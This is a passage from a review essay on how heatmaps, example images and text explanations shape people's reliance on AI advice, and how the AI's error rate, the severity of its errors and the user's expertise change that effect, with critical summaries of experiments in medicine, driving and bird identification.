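A larger experiment tested whether heatmaps protect doctors from an AI with a systematic fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. They saw predictions from an ordinary AI for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others, with biases such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays.

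| AI support | Change from accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost because of the biased AI. The 95% interval for that recovery runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore does not show that heatmaps lead doctors to accept biased advice, an effect that the bar charts had in the hiring experiment. A full recovery is very unlikely, but the data are still compatible with a recovery of more than half.

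The biased AI's heatmaps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. In an AI-focused task, such a map might have exposed the fault. But these clinicians were diagnosing a patient and may have had little reason to ask what the AI was doing. Two thirds of them did not know that an AI could have this kind of systematic bias.

### What people need in order to recognise an error

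People can recognise an error only if the explanation conflicts with something they know or can see. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how this works by having 26 people think aloud as they used an AI to predict a person's income from a table of facts or an occupation from a short biography. Participants overruled the AI for three kinds of reason:

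- They already had a strong opinion about the answer, and the AI disagreed.
- The explanation gave weight to a feature that they considered irrelevant, or counted it in the wrong direction.
- They knew of a limitation of AI that made the prediction unreliable.

Feature-based explanations, which show the weight of each input, mainly help people judge whether the AI used the right features, and only if they know which features matter. A heatmap over a bird's beak does not reveal an error to someone who does not know whether beaks distinguish the two species. That person may accept the label because the beak seems a plausible place to look.

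The example-based explanations gave more direct evidence. Participants saw two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. If the AI had been wrong about a very similar person, they could suspect it was wrong again, without knowing how it weighed income or education. Chen and colleagues found that these examples reduced overreliance and that participants with examples did better than either people or the AI alone. The feature-based explanations increased overreliance and did not improve decisions compared with no AI support.

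These numerical results are exploratory. Most of the 26 participants had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely than usual. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature-based explanations. The contents of the examples may matter a good deal, since similar images of lorikeets show what lorikeets look like but not how often the AI has mistaken another parrot for a lorikeet.

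People could also use the AI's uncertainty to spot errors, but a heatmap may hide it. Müller describes a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues in which saliency maps made people agree more with the AI when it was unsure and less when it was confident. If the AI was right more often when it was confident, then $C$ was negative and $W$ positive, which reduces accuracy at any error rate.

### Good explanations of wrong advice

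An explanation can be largely true even when the advice is wrong. For example, a text explanation may correctly describe a shadow in the lower lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is an infection. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists judged whether each piece of AI advice was right and separately rated how much of its explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7.

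The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, the finding with a heatmap, the finding with a generated text, or the finding with both. They said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

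Averaged over all cases, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people with the text were 6.2 points less accurate than people with the heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.

The formula shows how such a large difference can disappear from the average. Compared with the heatmap, the text raised acceptance of wrong advice by 6.2 points. Wrong advice made up 30% of the cases, so this lowered overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. To cancel that loss, the text had to raise acceptance of right advice by only about 2.7 points. Together, the two changes would raise agreement with the AI by about 3.7 points. The observed difference was similar, as people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with the text and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

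If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the text would have beaten the heatmap by 2.2 points. A hospital with a very accurate AI might conclude that text is better, even though it makes doctors worse at catching the AI's errors.

The quality of the explanation also mattered. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating into better and worse ones, which gives four combinations.

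| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Worse explanation | Revealing: the explanation looks wrong, and so is the advice | Confusing: the explanation gives people a reason to reject good advice |
| Better explanation | Misleading: true details make bad advice believable | Convincing: true details support good advice |

When the quality of the heatmap did not match the correctness of the advice, people were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. In the same situation, the combined display lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which was just short of statistical significance. When quality and correctness did match, the combined display raised accuracy significantly. The article reports this gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. The combined display would therefore improve accuracy overall if explanation and advice matched in more than about 48% of cases, using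 the smaller figure, or about 38%, using the larger.

Better explanations are therefore not always safer. If developers improve the heatmaps for wrong advice as much as those for right advice, more of the errors will come with believable evidence. Explanations help people detect errors only if they are visibly worse when the advice is wrong. In this study, the radiologists generally rated explanations of wrong advice much lower than explanations of right advice.

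However, the researchers selected cases so that explanations of every quality were well represented, which may have made mismatches more common than they would be in a hospital. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mismatches do harm, but weaker evidence about how much heatmaps would help or hurt in practice.

### Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and trust

People judge an AI by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both in large online experiments in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. Both affected how much people said they trusted the AI and how often they changed their predictions to match the AI's. The effect of stated accuracy also depended on observed accuracy.

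These experiments did not test explanations, but they show how two studies of the same heatmap could get different results for reasons unrelated to the heatmap. If one team tells participants that the AI is 95% accurate and the other says nothing about accuracy, the first group may accept nearly all of the advice from the start, so an explanation could hardly raise acceptance further. The same explanation might raise acceptance a lot in the second group.

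The effect of an explanation on average trust also depends on the error rate. Suppose a heatmap raises trust by one point when the AI is right and lowers it by one point when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, average trust changes by $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$ points. It rises by 0.8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, stays the same if the AI is right half the time, and falls if the AI is right less often than that. The heatmap could therefore reduce average trust in a study with many errors, even though it works as intended.

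Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, varied both the accuracy and the explanations of a classifier meant to detect offensive tweets. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and a faithful explanation could not make people trust a bad classifier. Nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. They failed differently from the charts in the hiring experiment, which were wrong but looked plausible.

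In both experiments, the trust people reported also diverged from the trust they showed in their behaviour. Papenmeier and colleagues found such a mismatch. In the hiring experiment, wrong scores lowered reported trust from 2.97 to 2.53 on a five-point scale, and trust was practically the same with and without charts. Yet people with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them. A questionnaire alone would have shown that the AI had made errors, but not how the explanation affected the way people dealt with them.

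An explanation can also change how accurate an AI seems. The clinicians in the X-ray study thought the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text explanations, although the two were equally accurate. They also ranked the heatmap last or next to last more often than any other display. Their preference for text was associated with poorer decisions when the advice was wrong.

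Outside image classification, an explanation can reveal errors that people would otherwise miss. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a simulator as passengers of an automated car that explained its actions in specific or vague terms. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car made few perception errors, but more anxious when the explanations revealed that it had misperceived something. Passengers felt less safe with vague explanations, even though these hid the errors.

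The study measured feelings of safety and anxiety, which are related to trust but not the same, and explanations in words may work differently from pictures. Still, it shows that the same style of explanation can have opposite effects depending on the AI's errors. The anxiety may also have been justified, since perception errors can be dangerous in traffic, so researchers should not automatically treat it as a drawback of the explanation.

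### Experiments with unusual error rates

Experimenters often show people many more errors than they would meet in practice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews. If they had chosen their 16 reviews at random, the AI would have been wrong on eight or more in only about one of every 1,500 samples. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) tested AI advice without explanations. Its physicians also read 16 cases, and the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses left out the correct one in eight of them.

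The choice of cases can affect both how many AI errors people see and which ones. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a retinopathy classifier that draws boxes around the image regions behind its decision. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, graded 60 images without AI, 60 with its predictions, and 60 with both predictions and boxes. The researchers picked 15 correctly classified and 5 misclassified images each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease.

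| | Test set | Each set of 60 images |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show disease | 26% | 67% |
| AI wrong, all images | 9.4% | 25% |
| AI wrong on healthy eyes | 2.3% | 25% |
| AI wrong on diseased eyes | 29.1% | 25% |

In the experiment, false alarms on healthy eyes were about eleven times as common as in the test set, while missed disease was slightly less common. Many of the boxes on healthy eyes therefore marked harmless spots as evidence of disease, and the researchers warned the doctors that this could happen. If boxes make false alarms more convincing, the experiment would exaggerate that harm, but it would not exaggerate any harm from missed disease.

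Djoumessi and colleagues reported that AI support with boxes improved accuracy for mild disease by 17.5% and reduced the time taken by about a quarter. These figures apply to the mix of images chosen for the study. The overall effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary screening, where there are fewer diseased eyes and far fewer false alarms.

Some researchers show participants too few AI errors to test for overreliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), all the diagnostic advice was correct. With $a = 1$, the formula reduces to $C$, so anything that makes people accept more advice will raise accuracy. A purely persuasive explanation would do as well as one that helped people recognise errors. The experiment can show that explanations help people accept correct advice, but not whether they also lead people to accept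 wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

Oversampling errors still makes sense for measuring $W$. With 60 images and an error rate of 9.4%, each ophthalmologist would see only five or six wrong predictions. Djoumessi and colleagues instead showed each of them 15. Researchers can then use the formula to correct for the artificial mix. Suppose an experiment with an error rate of 50% finds that a heatmap raises acceptance of right advice by 4 points and of wrong advice by 8. Accuracy in the experiment falls by 2 points. At an error rate of 5%, the same changes would give 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 8, a gain of 3.4 points.

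This correction requires separate results for right and wrong advice, not just overall accuracy. If accuracy falls by 2 points when the AI is wrong 50% of the time, the heatmap could also have lowered acceptance of right advice by 4 points without changing acceptance of wrong advice. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the same heatmap would lower accuracy by 3.8 points.

The correction also assumes that people would react to the heatmap the same way if errors were rare, which is doubtful. Someone who has just seen the AI fail several times may inspect every heatmap for signs of trouble, but may hardly look at one after 50 right answers in a row. After such a run, people might already accept 95% of the wrong advice without a heatmap. Adding one could then raise acceptance by at most 5 percentage points, less than the 8-point rise in the experiment.

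## How severe the consequences of a wrong decision are

The error rate doesn't measure how much harm the AI's mistakes cause. An AI that identifies parrots and an AI that identifies mushrooms may both be wrong in one case out of twenty, but eating a death cap that the AI called edible can be fatal. People deciding whether to eat a mushroom might therefore study a heatmap more carefully. They might also ignore it because no heatmap could reassure them enough, or follow the AI because they don't dare to trust their own judgement.

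### What counts as severe

Severity of harm is how bad the consequences of a wrong decision are, not how likely the error is. Words such as "risky" combine the two. An AI app that is wrong about one restaurant in five errs far more often than one that is wrong about one mushroom in a thousand, but most people would call the mushroom app riskier. Expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it does, so it can be the same for frequent minor errors and rare disastrous ones.

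A wrong decision may harm the person who makes it or somebody else. A mushroom picker may poison herself, while a radiologist's mistake may injure a patient. The radiologist may also suffer, through guilt or a lawsuit, but that depends partly on how other people judge her conduct, including whether she followed the AI. Equally severe harm could therefore lead the picker to check more carefully and the radiologist to choose the answer that is easiest to defend. The experiments below don't test this prediction, because none of them varied who would be harmed.

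Most of these experiments also rely on imagined harm. Researchers cannot expose participants to serious harm, so they describe a serious outcome or put a payment at risk. Visitors to the mushroom forest in Linz, for example, knew that nobody would eat their stew. When a payment is at risk, participants can actually lose money, but losing a few pounds may not feel much like misdiagnosing a patient.

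Misses and false alarms can also differ in severity. If an AI on a train misses a person on the tracks, that person may die, whereas a false alarm makes the train brake unnecessarily and arrive late. In medicine, a false alarm can be serious too if it leads to unnecessary surgery. How sure a person should be before acting depends on which mistake is worse, and calling a task "high-stakes" doesn't specify that.

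### When a change of belief changes the action

Suppose a picker thinks there is a probability $p$ that a mushroom is poisonous. Eating a safe one brings a benefit $B$, eating a poisonous one does harm $H$, and leaving it in the forest is worth nothing either way. On average, eating is better than leaving it if

$$(1-p)B - pH > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+H} = \frac{1}{1+H/B}$$

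If eating a poisonous mushroom is 99 times as bad as eating a safe one is good, a person should eat a mushroom only when the chance that it is poisonous is below 1%.

Suppose an explanation lowers her estimate from 10% to 5%, but she should still leave the mushroom. If the harm were 13 times the benefit, the threshold would be 1/14, or about 7%, and the explanation would change her decision from leaving the mushroom to eating it. If the harm were only four times the benefit, the threshold would be 20%, and she should eat the mushroom with or without the explanation. The drop from 10% to 5% changes the decision only when the harm is between 9 and 19 times the benefit.

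Informative explanations must sometimes raise her estimate as well as lower it. Suppose half of all mushrooms come with a reassuring explanation that lowers it to 5%, and the other half with a worrying one that raises it to 15%. The table shows what she should do and how much she gains from the explanations on average, counting the benefit from one safe mushroom as 1.

| Harm relative to benefit | Threshold | No explanation (10%) | Reassuring (5%) | Worrying (15%) | Average gain per mushroom |
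|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | eat | eat | eat | 0 |
| 7 times | 12.5% | eat | eat | leave | 0.10 |
| 13 times | 7.1% | leave | eat | leave | 0.15 |
| 99 times | 1% | leave | leave | leave | 0 |

The explanation's effect could therefore depend on severity without steadily growing or shrinking as severity increases. Researchers who compared only the top and bottom rows would find that the explanation didn't change decisions in either, and might conclude that severity does not matter. They could avoid this mistake by testing several levels of harm and by asking people how likely they think poison is, as well as what they would do.

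The same reasoning applies to any pair of mistakes. If a false alarm does harm $F$ and a miss does harm $M$, one should raise the alarm when the probability of danger is above $F/(F+M)$. This threshold stays the same if both mistakes become ten times worse, so greater severity should change it only if one mistake becomes worse relative to the other.

Accuracy is a problematic outcome measure because it counts every mistake equally, which amounts to setting $F = M$ in the formula and gives a threshold of 50%. A picker who sensibly leaves every mushroom with a 10% chance of being poisonous is scored as wrong on about nine in ten of them. If a description of severe harm makes participants more cautious, their accuracy may fall even though their decisions have become more reasonable.

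### More checking or more deference

On the cost-benefit account, people may also check the AI's answers more when a wrong decision would do more harm, because they have more to gain from checking. This could increase the effect of explanations, because people would study heatmaps they would otherwise ignore. But if the harm is so severe that they would check every answer even without a heatmap, adding one could save them time without improving their decisions.

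The pressure of a serious decision could instead make people defer to the AI, perhaps because they doubt their own judgement or want to share the responsibility. People who will accept the AI's answer regardless have little use for an explanation that might reveal an error.

| Response to more severe harm | Right advice | Wrong advice | Predicted explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More checking | people accept as much or more | people accept less | larger if they would otherwise ignore the explanation, smaller if they now check without it |
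| Stricter threshold | people reject more advice to eat, accept more advice to leave | the same pattern | depends on where the threshold lies |
| Deference to the AI | people accept more | people accept more | smaller |

These are predictions, and several could hold at once in different people. Researchers can tell whether people are checking the advice more or deferring to it if they report results separately for right and wrong advice. To detect a stricter threshold, they must also separate advice that something is safe from advice that it is dangerous, because changes in how often people accept each kind may cancel out when the two are combined.

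### Higher stakes and reliance

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether higher stakes make people rely on an AI more appropriately. The 52 participants looked for an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants judged 40 pictures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with the AI's diagnosis but no explanation. The AI's diagnosis was wrong for 12 of the pictures.

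The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and the treatment low-risk. They expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The 28 people in the raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, and they saw an on-screen warning as a reminder. They expected a £4.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. In the end, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.

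This design makes both mistakes more serious, since a miss could mean a death and a false alarm could mean an unnecessary invasive treatment. The bonus counted both mistakes equally, so the best decision threshold may have been much the same in both groups. The experiment is therefore better suited to testing whether higher stakes lead people to check the AI more or defer to it more.

Johnson had expected the higher stakes to improve accuracy and reduce overreliance, but accuracy did not differ significantly and overreliance was higher in the raised-stakes group. The two reliance ratios, which use each person's first answers, differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

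| Median | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.054 |

The results for overreliance and self-reliance are almost equally strong, though only the first is significant. Both have an effect size of r = 0.27, which with 52 people puts the p-value just below 0.05 for overreliance and just above it for self-reliance. Since Johnson compared the groups on several measures, this is weak evidence of deference. Overreliance could also easily increase without a noticeable change in accuracy, because accepting one more wrong diagnosis lowers a person's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

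The article also reports that people in the raised-stakes group took significantly longer to decide when they had the AI's advice. The stated difference is 0.44 standard deviations, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.12 in groups of this size, so either the stated difference or the reported significance is probably wrong.

Johnson then examined whether extra time helped when the person had first been right and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping the right answer about tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. According to the abstract, the raised-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. But the published estimates imply that the odds in this group hardly changed with time (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1), so extra time seems to have neither helped nor harmed them. Time was also not randomly assigned, and people may have taken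 longer over the pictures that confused them.

It is also unclear whether participants in the higher-stakes group felt that more was at stake. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so either the manipulation made little difference or the ratings were too close to the maximum to show one.

Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which seems to contradict Johnson's result. This is possibly because people can check a maze exit by tracing the route, whereas people in Johnson's experiment had to identify subtle symptoms in unfamiliar creatures. Johnson suggests that participants were uncertain and found it hard to check their own judgements, so pressure led them to defer to the AI. If so, higher stakes would make people more careful when they can verify the AI's answer and more dependent on it when they cannot. An explanation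 that helps people verify answers might then be most useful when the stakes are high. Neither experiment tested this, and they also differed in pay, since the maze experiment paid people per answer and the diagnosis experiment paid them for overall accuracy.

### One severe error among many right answers

Severe errors can reduce trust even when the error rate stays the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being military operators looking for security risks, or social-media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless, and in some it made none. The researchers varied whether the mistake was severe, as rated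 by 117 other people, and whether it came first, last or at a random point.

Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups (p = 0.039). Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. Participants who saw a severe error last saw no correct answers afterward that could have restored their trust.

The effect of severity is small. Freel and colleagues report an effect size equivalent to about 4% of the variation in trust, but their test statistic implies only about 1%. The evidence that severity matters more at the end is also uncertain, since the interaction between severity and timing weakened from p = 0.005 to p = 0.08 when they left out the groups that saw no errors. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. Average trust differed by 0.27 points between the two social-media groups that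 saw no errors, which is slightly more than the overall effect of severity.

Freel and colleagues found that ending on a severe error, compared with seeing no errors, lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military groups and 0.55 points in the social-media groups. The smaller drop was not significant after a strict correction for the many pairs of groups compared, but almost certainly would have been without it. They conclude that late, severe errors damaged trust only in the military setting, but this difference between settings is not well established. The two drops differ by 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 by a rough calculation from the published p-values.

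The experiment did not vary explanations, and it measured trust ratings rather than decisions. Even so, it suggests that in a heatmap study with only a few AI errors, the severity of the last error could change final trust ratings as much as a small effect of the heatmaps would. Researchers should therefore show the same errors at the same points to people with and without heatmaps.

### Missing a person on the railway tracks

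Severity also affects how people judge how well an AI performs. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed people sequences of ten images with pedestrians or workers near railway tracks. Red ellipses marked everyone a simulated AI had detected. In each of three experiments, 33 participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 on 48 sequences. Müller told them that the AI could not assess danger and that its only task was to detect people.

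Participants still took danger into account. In the first experiment, they gave perfect detection an average rating of 95. When the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, the rating depended strongly on where those people were.

| Position of the missed person | Less than 40 m away | 40 to 80 m | More than 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the path of the train | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Outside the path of the train | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

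The largest effect in the experiment was the gap of almost 46 points between the most and least dangerous positions, and the other two experiments had gaps of about 40 points. People seem to have judged the AI partly on whether the train would avoid a collision, although they knew this was not its task. However, a person on the tracks is also more central to the scene, and the positions came from different videos that differed in other ways. For instance, Müller notes that the sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger.

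Müller also compared misses with false alarms, such as an ellipse on a safety vest that nobody was wearing. Misses scored 65.3 and false alarms 78.8, as one would expect if people consider a collision worse than a delay. But much of this difference came from missed people on the tracks, where there were hardly any false alarms for comparison. For people and objects beside the tracks, misses scored lower than false alarms at close range (68.5 against 77.8), but the ratings did not differ significantly at larger distances. Participants apparently cared more about a mistake's possible consequences than about its type.

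The red ellipses resemble a visual explanation, and the screen described them as what the AI had attended to. Because every participant saw them, the experiments do not show how explanations affect these ratings. They suggest that severity can distort people's judgments even when the task is focused on the AI. Two people auditing the same detector could reach different verdicts because one happens to see its misses close to a train and the other on a distant platform.

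### Explanation errors in a self-driving car

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) varied the accuracy of explanations rather than their presence. The 232 participants watched videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions on the dashboard and aloud. Each person saw nine driving situations in three versions. The car drove the same way in all three versions, but its explanation was accurate ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), gave the wrong reason (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), or got both the action and the reason wrong.

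| Average response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Severity was part of the study in two ways. One was what would have happened if the car had done what it wrongly said it was doing. For example, a car going straight might announce a left turn that would have led to a detour or a crash. Wrong descriptions that implied a crash lowered confidence in the car's driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction with the explanation by 0.46. Comfort fell by 0.38 points, but this was not significant (p = 0.07).

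Participants also rated how dangerous the situation itself was. In more dangerous situations, they were less comfortable relying on the car. But compared with an accurate explanation, a wrong reason lowered comfort and confidence less in these situations than in safer ones. When both action and reason were wrong, the danger of the situation did not significantly change the effect of the error. Kaufman and colleagues write in their abstract that severity and potential harm amplified the effect of errors, but this was true only of the harm from the imagined crash, not of the danger of the situation.

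Perhaps people in dangerous situations were uneasy even with an accurate explanation, so they had less comfort to lose when it was wrong. The estimate is uncertain, though, because Kaufman and colleagues compared 24 driving situations rather than assigning danger at random. The more dangerous situations also tended to be harder to drive in (a correlation of 0.69), and difficulty had the opposite effect, increasing the loss of comfort from a wrong reason. With so few situations, it is hard to separate the effects of danger and difficulty.

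### Varying both severity and explanation

An experiment can show whether severity changes the effect of explanations only if it varies both. The experiments above varied severity but did not compare people who had an explanation with people who did not. The mushroom experiments added heatmaps and similar images while the imagined danger stayed the same.

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) varied both the severity of the consequences and the explanation, although the explanation was only described in words. The study used 128 short scenarios in which an AI helped plan a customer's meals or determine a convicted person's prison sentence. Anyone who examined the AI model could understand exactly why it had made a decision in half of the scenarios, while nobody could in the rest. The scenarios also varied who made the final decision, how the model was trained and what other information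 was available. Each of 320 people rated one meal scenario and one prison scenario on four-point scales.

People rated the prison process as less trustworthy than the meal process (2.0 vs. 2.4) and an interpretable model as more trustworthy than a black box (2.4 vs. 2.1). The interaction between stakes and interpretability was not significant, which suggests that promising an understandable model raises trust by about as much for a prison sentence as for a meal.

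However, the study could easily have missed a moderate interaction. The standard error of the difference between the two interpretability effects is about 0.1 points, calculated roughly from the published standard deviations. If interpretability had raised trust by 0.2 points for meals and 0.4 points for sentences, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

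The meal and prison sentence scenarios also differ in more than severity. Many participants objected that an AI lacks the empathy or moral sense to punish somebody, but none raised this objection about a meal plan. Explaining how the model works would not address it. Participants also never saw an actual explanation or had to accept or reject any advice. Ashoori and Weisz therefore tested how stakes affect the appeal of an interpretable model, which may have little to do with how stakes affect the use of a heatmap.

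A later experiment on advice also found that people judge it more critically when the stakes are higher. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults gave 1,140 ratings of advice on imagined money problems, such as buying travel insurance or investing for the long term. The eight problems covered every combination of high or low stakes, high or low uncertainty, and whether an established financial principle could settle the question. The researchers had ChatGPT generate advice in the style of an AI assistant, then wrote versions by hand in the style of a professional planner and of an online community, keeping the recommendation and main reasons the same.

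High stakes made people more concerned that the advice was harmful or misleading (by 0.44 standard deviations) and lowered their ratings of how clear, well reasoned and suitable it was (by 0.24). Concern was lower when an established principle could settle the question, which fits the idea that people worry less about advice they can verify. The researchers had checked the advice for accuracy, so the higher concern does not show that people were better at spotting bad advice.

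This experiment varied how the reasons sounded but gave reasons to everyone, and it included no visual explanations. Kapadia and colleagues planned to test whether stakes change how strongly these judgements of the advice are related to trust and intended reliance. Those tests cannot show whether adding an explanation has a larger effect when more money is at stake. Each combination also had only one scenario, so the high-stakes problems may have differed from the low-stakes ones in ways other than severity.

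### Error rate and severity together

A person trying to minimise expected harm would respond to the error rate multiplied by the severity of each error. An AI that errs in 1% of cases and costs her £100 per error does the same damage, on average, as one that errs in 10% of cases and costs her £10 per error. The cost-benefit account of checking predicts that she will check both equally if she knows their error rates and they are equally hard to check. The action threshold also combines probability and harm.

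The available evidence suggests that people do not penalize an AI in proportion to the number of errors it makes. In Müller's first experiment, missing someone in two of the ten images lowered the AI's rating from 95 to about 69, and missing someone in all ten lowered it to about 58. Five times as many misses increased the drop only from about 26 points to about 37. Ratings did not differ significantly between missing someone in three images and in all ten. The position of the missed person affected ratings much more than the number of misses did.

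Participants may have judged whether the AI missed a person for dangerously long, in which case further misses of the same person would add little. That would be a sensible way to judge a detector on a train, which needs to detect a person in time but not in every frame. The number of affected images in a sequence also differs from an error rate across independent cases. Müller analysed frequency and danger separately, so the published results do not show whether extra misses mattered more when the person was on the tracks.

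A second mistake in the same sequence also lowered scores less than the same kind of mistake did on its own. In Müller's third experiment, a miss together with a false alarm scored 6.4 points lower than a miss alone. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone scored about 16 points lower than perfect detection. A wrongly marked safety vest seems to have mattered less once people had seen the AI overlook somebody.

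Kaufman and colleagues' results also do not fit the idea that people simply multiply the size of an explanation error by the danger of the situation. If they did, a wrong reason should have reduced comfort more in dangerous situations, but it reduced comfort less. The higher penalty for descriptions that implied a crash is closer to the prediction. People may weigh the consequences of the particular error without factoring in the general danger of the surroundings.

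An experiment could directly test whether people respond to the expected loss (the chance of an error multiplied by its cost) or mainly to the severity of each error. In one group, the AI would be wrong in 5% of cases and each wrong decision would cost the participant £1. In the other, it would be wrong in 20% of cases and each wrong decision would cost 25p. Participants who accepted all the advice would lose 5p per case on average in either group. If people respond to the expected loss and know both the error rate and the cost, they should check the AI equally often in the two groups. If they respond mainly to severity, they should check more often in the £1 group.

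Researchers could then give half of each group a heatmap to test whether the heatmap's effect also depends on the product. They would have to compare acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, because the error rate alone can change the effect on accuracy.

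## Who decides, and when the explanation is shown

The same explanation from the same AI may help one person and mislead another. An ornithologist can tell whether three photographs of warblers all show one species, while a beginner may see only three small yellow birds. The effect may also depend on whether people answer before they see the AI's advice, and whether they look at the explanation at all.

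Personal traits can explain conflicting results only if they are moderators, meaning that they change the effect of the explanation. Suppose experts stick with a correct answer against wrong advice 60% of the time and beginners 20%, and a heatmap lowers both figures by 10 points. The heatmap then has the same effect on both groups, even though expertise makes a big difference to their decisions.

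### Experts and beginners

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, used a short bird quiz to sort 136 people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation, which was either a text or three similar images. The AI was wrong on six birds. For half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the explanation was "correct", meaning only that it fitted the species the AI had named. When the AI was wrong, a "correct" image explanation therefore showed three photographs of the wrong species.

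Those photographs misled experts. When experts were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they didn't. The mismatched photographs may sometimes have supported the expert's answer. In one example, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers.

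Experts resisted wrong advice more often than non-experts with every kind of explanation, but this difference does not show that the explanations affected the two groups differently. When the advice was wrong, the correctness of the explanation did not interact significantly with expertise, though the experiment had little chance of detecting such an interaction. The published percentages imply that the non-experts, working alone, correctly identified only 46 of their 636 birds. If the AI was wrong on half of those, they had about 23 right answers to abandon, spread over two explanation formats, each with correct and incorrect explanations.

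When the advice was right, correct explanations increased switching to the AI's answer more among non-experts than among experts (interaction p = 0.001). Most of the effect on non-experts came from images. They switched 26 points more often when an image explanation was correct than when it was incorrect, compared with 3 points for texts. The article also states at one point that non-experts switched more often with incorrect explanations, which contradicts these figures. Experts accepted right advice more often with images than with texts, while non-experts accepted it more often with texts (interaction p = 0.040).

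These interactions show that the quality and format of an explanation affect experts and non-experts differently. The experiment did not test whether expertise changes the effect of having an explanation, because nobody saw the AI's answer without one.

Spitzer and colleagues also asked participants whether they preferred information in words or pictures. This preference interacted with the format of the explanation (p = 0.044). People who preferred words made better decisions with text explanations, and the others did better with images. This result is plausible, but the researchers tested 18 hypotheses, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong among that many tests.

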